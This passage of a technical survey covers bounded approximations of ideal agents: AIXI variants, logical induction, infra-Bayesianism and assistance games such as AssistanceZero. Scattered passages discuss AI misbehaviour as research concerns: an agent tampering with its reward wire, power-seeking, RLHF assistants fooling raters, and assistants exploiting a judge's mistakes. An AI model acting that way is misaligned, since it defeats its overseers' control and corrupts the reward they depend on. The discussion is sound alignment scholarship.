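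Only small networks were practical to train. Larger ones predicted better, and training on program outputs also helped with other kinds of sequence, which suggests that the networks had learned something general. But no training set can cover many programs. If each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, a trillion samples contain any particular 40-bit program about once, and almost certainly don't contain a particular 100-bit program. On longer programs, the network has to generalise, and there is no theorem establishing how well it will do so.

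Since then, theorists have begun to describe ordinary language models in the same terms. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge network to predict internet text can be seen as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with planning added. Genewein and colleagues leave open how closely today's AI agents follow this design, and call their own arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also list continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning as weaknesses of current models.

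This is a reasonable way to understand why prediction turned out to be so useful, but it is weak evidence that language models share AIXI's properties. Almost any improving predictor could be described as approaching the ideal. Internet text is also a very particular sample of what programs can produce, and developers then train the network further to act in ways people reward.

| Version | Can it run? | Generality | Optimality | Proof |
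|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | In principle, at absurd cost | Limited to agents within l and t | Beats agents within those limits | Kept, for that narrower claim |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Yes, on small problems | Limited to patterns in recent experience | Approached with enough data and simulations | Kept only for worlds that context trees can describe |
| Self-AIXI | No | Kept | Only in the long run | Needs extra assumptions or random exploration |
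| Networks trained on programs | Yes | Depends on how the network generalises | Unknown | Lost once training is imperfect |

### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it can't consider a world that contains itself or another agent like it. A version of AIXI that needed less computation would have the same limitation if it considered only worlds simpler than itself.

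The obvious fix is to let the agent predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that this version can fail in an extremely simple world where each percept just repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns the rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. A standard adjustment, which rescales the predictions so that their probabilities add up to one, lets the agent learn any deterministic world. It is not known whether this also works in worlds that involve chance.

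A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device. Normally such a device would be impossible, because a program could query the device about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly on the borderline. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with both answers.

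If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, they include the agent itself. In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth when they give some probability to what is actually happening, including the other players' strategies. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who reason about that set. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, two such players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time.

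Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approach the behaviour of an agent that uses one. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. Surprisingly, letting an agent reason about itself makes it easier to compute. This is because the oracle already fixes an answer for programs that never stop, so the agent doesn't have to.

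"Easier" here doesn't mean faster, since the program's guesses might take longer than the age of the universe to settle, and nobody would know when they had. Wyeth and Hutter call the lack of a computational limit a serious weakness, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents all use the same oracle.

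Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build agents that form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent playing this game against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. These agents converge to behaviour that is best according to their own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions they never try. They still start from a universal prior, so they offer a theory of how interacting agents might reason but not a way to build one with less computation.

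### What use is an agent that nobody can run?

AIXI maximises a reward that arrives as part of its input, and nothing in its equation refers to what people want, so it is not an alignment scheme. Hutter assumed that people would control the reward and could use it to dictate what is good and what is wrong. Suppose that, so far, the reward has always been high when the operators were pleased. This record fits a program in which reward depends on their approval, but it also fits one in which reward depends on the signal in a particular wire. Once AIXI can interfere with the wire, it has a reason to consider doing so. Researchers can study this failure on paper, without building a dangerous agent, and they know that neither poor prediction nor poor planning causes it.

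Supporters also value AIXI as an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. The comparison overstates AIXI's usefulness, because engineers can measure how far an engine falls short of its thermodynamic limit, while AIXI's score is itself uncomputable. Leike and Hutter set a stricter test, that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to be of any use in guiding practical research. Their repaired, approximate version of AIXI only just passes, since limit-computability puts no bound on the amount of computation required.

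Theorems about the ideal agent can also seem to prove more than they do. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that universal agents seek power even when it brings no immediate reward. The paper measures power by how strongly an agent's actions influence what happens next, and adds a term to Self-AIXI that pulls its predicted behaviour towards the best possible behaviour. As the agent learns, the gap between the two closes, which raises one part of the measure to its maximum. The other part is the influence itself, and the closing gap doesn't show that the agent moves towards situations where it has more influence. The added term also refers to the best possible policy, which a real agent wouldn't know. The argument adds little to the simpler one that power helps an agent collect reward, though power-seeking may well be a danger in capable agents.

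Critics object that AIXI averages over all computable worlds, most of which are nothing like ours. Critics of unbounded analysis suspect that AIXI's flaws also come from the idealisation. If they are right, failures proved for AIXI, like guarantees, may not carry over to a practical agent.

AIXI's failures seem more likely than its guarantees to carry over to practical versions. An agent only has to notice that tampering with its reward signal works, which it can do without considering every program. But a guarantee that the agent will give the right hypothesis enough weight depends on a sum over all programs, which every practical version has to truncate.

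## How should an agent reason when it cannot work out what its beliefs imply?

Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, and nobody is likely to compute it. A sensible person betting on whether it is a 7 would put the probability at about 10%, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer.

The problem comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The definition of π fixes every digit. If a given digit is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives a probability of zero. The agent must therefore assign either 0% or 100%, and it has to know which is right.

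Uncertainty about a fact that computation alone could settle is called logical uncertainty. An agent can work out an unknown digit of π by thinking longer, but it can't learn how a coin landed in another room that way. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. Probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and later writers proposed applying this rule only after someone has proved the implication. An agent that hasn't computed a digit of π may then assign 10% probability to its being a 7, but it may also assign 99%.

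Full consistency also takes too much computation. Even for claims built from simple yes-or-no statements, finding a contradiction can be as hard as any problem in NP. For arithmetic in general, no program can decide in every case whether a contradiction exists. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes the resulting worry in philosophy that agents with limited reasoning power cannot follow Bayesian rules at all. An agent that has to decide whether a piece of code is safe to run faces the same problem as the person betting on π, because the code already determines what will happen, even if the agent cannot work it out.

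### The best program for a given machine

One response is to judge the program that produces an agent's beliefs and actions, and not each belief or action separately. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs this program:

l* = argmax(l ∈ L) V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. V is the average value, by the designers' standards, of what happens when M runs a program l from L in those environments. Slow computation lowers V because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

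Russell and Subramanian compare this with two older standards. Under the first, a program is rational if it eventually finds the right action, but a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under the second, an agent is rational if it chooses the best sequence of computations to carry out before it acts. But working out which computations are worthwhile also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

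Limits can also change which behaviour is rational. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, unlimited reasoners betray each other in every round. But players with sufficiently limited memory can settle into almost complete cooperation, according to a theorem that Abraham Neyman proposed in 1985 and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1994. A theorist who solved the unlimited case first and added the limits afterwards could easily miss this.

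Suppose a quiz machine has one second to state the probability that a given digit of π is a 7, and its penalty is the square of its error. The questions range from early digits to digits as distant as the 10¹⁰⁰th. A good program computes the early digits and answers 10% for the rest, assuming that 7s are about as common as other digits. No program that finishes in a second is likely to do much better on the distant digits, so 10% is a reasonable answer for this machine.

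If the quiz has only one question, the best program prints the correct answer, 0% or 100%, without calculating anything. This program is tiny and runs instantly, but nobody knows which answer it should print. Anyone who wants to prove the agent optimal must therefore work out the digit, even though the agent no longer has to.

Finding the best program may be intractable for more ordinary tasks too. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. The memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they had not identified the best one. The search only has to happen once, before anyone uses the agent, so designers can use far more computation on it than the agent uses on a move. But designers' resources are limited too, and finding the best way for them to search is another problem of the same kind.

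Russell and Subramanian solve much simpler cases. The agent has a list of ready-made decision procedures, and its designers know how long each takes and how good its decisions are on average. Their example is a machine that must read the address on a letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds. Running only the slowest procedure scores 0.21 on average, because it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time. Running all three, fastest first, scores 0.25, because the machine can use the best result it has when the deadline arrives.

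Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if speeding up the machine by some fixed factor would make the program at least as good as the best program for the original machine, on all sufficiently complex problems of a given type. Complexity theory ignores constant factors in a similar way. Some programs meet the standard whatever the deadline turns out to be. For example, an agent can run a method designed for one second, then one designed for two, then four, and so on. Whenever someone interrupts it after the first second, it has finished a method designed for more than a quarter of the time that has passed. However, the fixed factor can be as large as a million, so a program that meets the standard may need a much more expensive computer to match the best program.

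Deep learning fits this framework quite well. Developers choose an architecture and a budget, then search for weights that give a high average score. But they can't prove that the result is bounded-optimal without ruling out every other setting of the weights, and there are far too many to check. They can much more easily prove that a network isn't optimal, by training a better one of the same size.

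A proof that a program is optimal on average would not rule out a disastrous mistake on a rare input. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best decision procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, so people might not be able to check it by reading it.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

A traditional argument for probability theory is that an agent with inconsistent beliefs will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues keep probabilities but weaken the demand for consistency, requiring the agent to resist only bettors with limited computing time.

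"Logical Induction" models the agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The agent posts new prices every day, while a slow process releases proven theorems. For example, it might release on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, and its computing time grows at most polynomially with n.

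A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. Each day, these gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's holdings under every combination of true and false claims that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each share bought after the proof appears, so its profit grows without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

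Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate logical uncertainty with digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that traders cannot compute the digits in time. The nth digit would be a poor example because a program can compute it in polynomial time, so traders could work it out by day n and the market price would have to reflect it. Suppose a share pays $1 if a given digit is a 7, and a tenth of the digits are 7s. If the market priced these shares at 15 cents, a trader could sell them and make an average of 5 cents on each. If it priced them at 5 cents, a trader could make the same profit by buying. The prices therefore have to approach 10 cents.

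This theorem assumes that traders can't find any pattern in the digits, even by looking at the market's prices. Nobody has proved this about π, or even that 7s make up a tenth of its digits. If a fast program could find positions where 7s were more common, traders would use it and the prices would change to match.

Other properties follow from similar arguments. If a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price eventually settles. If the price of a theorem settled below $1, traders could keep buying the theorem at a profit, so its price must approach $1.

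A logical inductor also learns some patterns long before they are proved. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program proves any particular case, but each case takes longer than the last. A logical inductor eventually assigns a high probability to the nth case by day n, however long the program takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

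A claim about the market itself may have no stable price. Suppose a claim is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, the market could not settle on a price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so that between the prices at which a trader buys and sells, there is one at which it does neither. They also show that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs, which would be useful to an agent that modifies itself.

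"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that begins with a list of all polynomial-time traders. On day n it takes the first n, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader would make almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so setting such prices each day prevents every trader on the list from exploiting it.

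Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction algorithm searches for prices by brute force. With 100 claims and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ sets of prices to try, and each claim can be true or false, which gives up to 10³⁰ combinations to check for each set. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each theorem, because such a program could be used to decide which statements have proofs.

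The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes two further criticisms of logical inductors in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). They receive theorems in a fixed order instead of choosing which computations to run, and their guarantees cover their beliefs but not how well they achieve goals.

A deep-learning system that runs in polynomial time can't be a logical inductor, because a trader whose running time grows as a higher power of n could compute facts that the system can't and profit from them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that restricting the traders further, for instance to running times proportional to n², would give inductors that need less computation but are less intelligent. The agent would still need more computing time than any of the traders.

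Experiments can't establish whether a market is a logical inductor either, because changing its prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is one. Developers could test a finite version by checking whether programs that use little compute can profit by betting against a model's stated probabilities on a fixed set of questions. This would be a useful test of calibration, but passing it would not make the theorems about logical inductors apply to the model.

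### Guarantees for agents that learn

Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims at a mathematical theory of agents that act and learn. It starts from AIXI, and the first problem on its list is that real agents have limited computing power. The usual guarantee in this field is a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses because it didn't know from the start what kind of world it was in. A good bound shows that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

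Such a bound can be purely statistical, limiting how much experience an agent needs but not how long it computes after each observation. For example, a learner that has seen the first thousand digits of π might have enough data to identify the rule that produces them, but it still couldn't compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

Efficient learning algorithms exist for some simple worlds. A Markov decision process is a world that moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action. If such a world has few states and no mistake is irreversible, an agent can learn to act almost optimally in polynomial time. But a world of 100 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10¹⁰⁰ states, so the agent needs a way to exploit the world's structure.

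Irreversible mistakes, or traps, cause a separate problem. Suppose one button leads permanently to high reward and another permanently to none, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't find out by experimenting, because the first press can't be undone. No algorithm can guarantee low regret in both possible worlds. An agent can instead aim to do well on average over the worlds it considers possible, but finding the best such plan, or even approximating it, is NP-hard even when there are only a few worlds and each is simple and deterministic. Kosoy suggests starting with actions that people already know to be safe and using them to discover others, though she expects guarantees of optimality to become intractable once the agent has to take risks.

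Kosoy wants to find what she calls a frugal universal prior. It would favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI's prior does, and be rich enough to describe the real world, but for each hypothesis an agent could find a good plan in polynomial time. One starting point is a language for building large worlds out of independent parts and processes on different timescales. An agent can compute the best plan for a world written in this language in time polynomial in the length of the world's description. This result covers only planning in a known world, and in 2023 Kosoy still listed efficient learning as a topic for future research.

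### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A limited agent also has to handle a world that none of its hypotheses describes correctly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that this is normal, because an agent that has to work with all its hypotheses is, like AIXI, too complex for any one of them to describe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents this problem as the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Kosoy's agenda.

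In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by its worst average result over the set. One hypothesis might be that the chance of a 7 at certain distant positions in π is between 5% and 15%. If a share that pays $1 for a 7 costs 4 cents, the agent buys it, because it expects to gain at least 1 cent. At 10 cents it neither buys nor sells, because either could lose 5 cents on average. A logical inductor has to set a single price for the share, but this agent can keep a range of probabilities.

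*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm for agents of this kind and proves an upper bound on its regret for certain families of hypotheses. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In Kosoy's version, each option has an unknown set of possible distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best result it could guarantee if it knew the sets. The bound is a statistical result, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* had listed the computational complexity of learning in this setting as an open question.

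*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses that question. It also points out that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight, the target in some related work. The easier target probably makes useful guarantees easier to prove, but it also makes them weaker, because if the world turns out better than the worst case, an agent can meet the target and still earn far less than it could have.

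*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also implements the framework in working code for finite problems. Each element of a hypothesis has a probability part and a constant added to the expected reward. The constant accounts for value from outcomes that the agent has since ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the computation stays manageable in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ states.

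| Setting | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Few states, no traps | Bounded | Polynomial time |
| Worlds with traps | No bound in general | NP-hard even to approximate the best plan |
| Worlds built from simple parts | Bounds still to be proved in 2023 | Polynomial-time planning in a known world |
| Kosoy's imprecise bandits | Bounded for certain families | Left open in 2023 |
| Frugal universal prior | Sought | Sought |

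Infra-Bayesianism may also help with logical uncertainty. Kosoy proposes a metacognitive agent, which can run programs of its choice and learn from the output. In the quiz about π, it could decide whether another second of computation was worth the time. No algorithm can work out what every program does, so none of the agent's hypotheses could be completely right, and it would need hypotheses that leave some things open. The proposal is still a research direction and has no efficient algorithm.

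Kosoy thinks that deep-learning algorithms, including the transformers behind language models, may already use something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of why they generalise could supply the missing guarantee. She doesn't prioritise developing that theory, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable. Nobody has proved a regret bound for a large language model acting in the real world, and the traps would remain a problem even if the model's prior were right.

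### An agent inside a larger computation

Another way to define an agent's limits is to make the agent part of the computation it has to predict. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a world made of cells that all follow the same local rule, using the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares where each square's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The game can simulate any computer program, so a finite region of the grid could contain an agent. Unlike the embedded versions of AIXI, this agent is finite from the start. The world is always larger than the agent, and there are patterns of behaviour the agent cannot produce.

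Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a measure of how well such an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past inputs and outputs. The interactivity score is high when the future is complicated but the past helps to predict it. An agent's maximum interactivity provably depends on its capacity.

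The exact score is uncomputable in general, and even for a finite agent, calculating it would take more resources than the agent has. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore use prediction errors instead. They freeze a copy of a predictor, let the original keep learning, and measure how much the learning reduces the error.

Approximation changes the meaning of "complicated". Suppose an agent only recites distant digits of π. Its exact interactivity is low because a short program generates the digits, which makes the future simple. Its approximate interactivity is also low, but this is because the digits look random to a small predictor, and learning doesn't help it predict them.

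Deep networks can be tested against the approximate version. In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that a predictor could follow if it continued learning, but not if it was frozen. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units (ReLUs) failed to sustain such behaviour, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which are much less expressive, sustained it by producing slowly changing waves, and they scored higher when they had more layers.

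Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent maximising this score does worse if it ever stops learning. If useful agents also had to keep learning to perform well, that would be a problem for safety testing, because they would keep changing after the test. However, the proof depends heavily on the choice of score, because a predictor that stops changing is identical to its frozen copy and so has zero interactivity by definition. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with a different goal, such as booking flights or answering questions about π, must keep learning to do its job well.

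## Can an assistant plan well while uncertain what its user wants?

An assistant that books flights has to start planning before it knows everything its user wants. The user may hate night flights and not think to say so. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about the user's goal, among other things, and learning that goal is part of its task.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a machine. It has these parts:

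- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and the machine
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible goals, of which only the human knows the real one, θ
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which both players receive
- P₀, the starting probabilities of the states and goals
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

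The players share one objective, which is to maximise their expected return:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a kitchen where a human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) but can't tell the machine which. In each round, the human and the machine each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. Both score 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. The machine can safely start with meat, which both recipes need, but then it has to infer the meal from what the human does.

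Assistance games differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant on people's comparisons of answers. An assistant trained with RLHF can get more reward by fooling the people who rate it. In an assistance game, fooling the human brings no reward, because the reward depends on the human's real goal. The assistant benefits from learning that goal, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections.

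The human also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a machine that saw this might well infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the machine can take this as a request for 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

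Older methods of inferring goals don't account for this, because they model a person as acting alone while a machine watches. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) proves that this assumption puts a hard limit on what the machine can infer, however rational the person is.

### Turning two planners into one

Planning for two players who see different things is computationally very hard. Each player needs an instruction for every sequence of private observations, and the value of those instructions depends on what the other player will do. The general problem is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

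Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a much easier way to plan in assistance games, where the human's only private information is the goal. They use an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know the goal. In each round, the coordinator tells the machine which action to take and gives the human a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single agent can't see the full state of the world. The number of hidden states is only |S| × |Θ|, the number of world states times the number of goals, so a thousand world states and ten goals make 10,000. They prove that the coordinator can do as well as any pair of players. To act optimally, the pair also needs to know only the current state and the machine's belief, which is the probability it gives each goal.

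POMDPs are still very hard to solve. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether any plan reaches a given score is PSPACE-complete when the number of rounds is limited. Omid Madani and colleagues later showed that without a limit the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it for every POMDP. The undecidability matters less in practice, because discounting future rewards lets a planner ignore the distant future and still come close to the best score. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a reward 100 rounds away counts for only 0.6% of an immediate one.

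These theorems cover all POMDPs, including ones where the hidden part keeps changing, so they don't settle whether an assistance game, where the goal stays the same, is easier. Alan Fern and colleagues showed that helping someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even if nothing in the world happens by chance.

### How the human's knowledge speeds up planning

The coordinator also has far too many options. A rule assigns a human action to every goal, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules, and each can be paired with any of the machine's actions. In a kitchen with two ingredients, where each player has three choices, six recipes give 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options per round, and twenty recipes give about 10 billion.

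Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules. Their method plans backwards from the last round, so when it reaches a given round, it already has the machine's planned response to anything the human might do. Because the human knows the goal, the method can directly calculate the human's best action for each goal. It then has to compare only the machine's three actions, instead of 2,187 options. This cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, and they prove that the resulting plan is still optimal.

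In their tests with two ingredients, the new method cut the time to solve the game from 4.4 seconds to 0.07 with two recipes, and from 395 seconds to 0.11 with three, about 3,500 times faster. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.3 seconds.

The new method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as the planner has a formula for how likely the human is to choose each action given its value. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means a more rational human.

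In some of the solutions, the human signals that they want a sandwich by doing nothing for a round. Waiting makes no progress, but the machine can infer that the human doesn't want soup, because someone who did would have taken tomatoes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the machine's belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it sees.

This means the machine can do badly if it is wrong about how people behave. In a simulated kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the human and machine made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught as the machine expected. This fell to about 70% when the human acted rationally but didn't teach, and about 40% when the human did neither. A very preliminary pilot study offers weak evidence that real people do teach.

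### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

Exact planning needs a probability for every goal, which is easy for six recipes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any computer to list. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. The assistant helps someone build a house whose plan only that person can see. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1.

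Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the human's behaviour by training a network to imitate recordings of people building, then looked for the machine's best response to that network. This makes the problem a POMDP in which the human is part of the environment. The planner no longer computes how the human should teach, so the machine can use only the hints that the simulated human happens to give.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried training the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but contributed nothing when the plan was hidden. They think the reward was too noisy. If the assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it gains 0.2 on average but brings a penalty 40% of the time. The shared reward also varies with the human's moves. Early in training, most of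 the assistant's guesses are wrong, so it learns to leave the blocks alone.

PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a separate training signal for choosing the right block. They warn that the change in reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building. Making a scheme easier to train can thus remove the property that made it attractive.

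Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. A single network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
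- a probability for each action the human might take next

The assistant uses these predictions in a tree search. Each simulation picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions, and works out the new state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the network's predictions of the house. When the simulation reaches a state not yet in the tree, the network estimates the reward from there on, and the search updates the value of the actions that led to it. The assistant then favours the actions the search tried most often. Training teaches the network to choose those actions without searching, and to predict the real house and the human's real actions.

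The reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that location, so the search doesn't have to add up 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. It needs only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of the ten options at each of the 1,100 locations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with the simulated human on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
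|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Switching off the search made no real difference, so training had successfully distilled it into the network.

### Results with real people

An assistant for real people needs a realistic simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated humans. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, but they were poor models of people because they completed at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Three imitated recordings of real players. They predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The other three combined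 imitation with tree search, and the best of these completed 44% in five minutes. The recordings came from only five people playing 18 games.

The researchers trained a new assistant with this last model and tested it with 16 participants. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a network trained to imitate such a helper. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, none of the helpers had seen the houses before.

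People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it would remove others from the same row. This is promising, but a study of 16 people building small houses can't show how the method would work for goals that are harder to define.

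### The computing bill and the missing guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues don't report the total compute they used, but it can be roughly estimated from their settings. Training lasted 500 iterations, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, so the assistant made about 8.2 million moves. At 100 simulations per move, the network ran about 820 million times. Judging by the size of its layers, each run takes around 14 billion operations, so the total is about 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is roughly a fifty-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

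The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the simulated human, which ran its own search in the final version. The code's download page, PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, also refers to a saved network numbered 2000, so training may have lasted more than 500 iterations. Even so, training used little compute by current standards. After training, a graphics card from 2017 could run about 20 simulations per move in real time.

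AssistanceZero replaces the exact belief over goals with a network's predictions for each location. If a house is equally likely to have stone walls or wooden ones, the network would give each location in the walls a 50% chance of stone, but the same numbers also describe walls of randomly mixed blocks. After the human places one stone block, the network can predict stone for the rest, but only if it has learned that walls are usually made of one material. No theorem limits the error in its predictions. Malik and colleagues proved that their sampling planner approaches the best plan as the number of simulations grows, but this proof doesn't cover a planner that relies on a network's predictions of the goal.

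Even a perfect planner isn't guaranteed to do well if its model of the human is wrong, because it finds the best response to the model rather than to the real person. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants with simulated humans that the assistants hadn't trained with, those trained with the two unrealistically efficient builders did worst.

### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games to train language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge has access to the goal, the assistant couldn't earn a reward just by fooling the simulated user. But an assistant could learn to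 exploit the judge's mistakes, which brings back part of the problem that assistance games were supposed to solve. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hidden tests that the finished code must pass, which would be harder to exploit.

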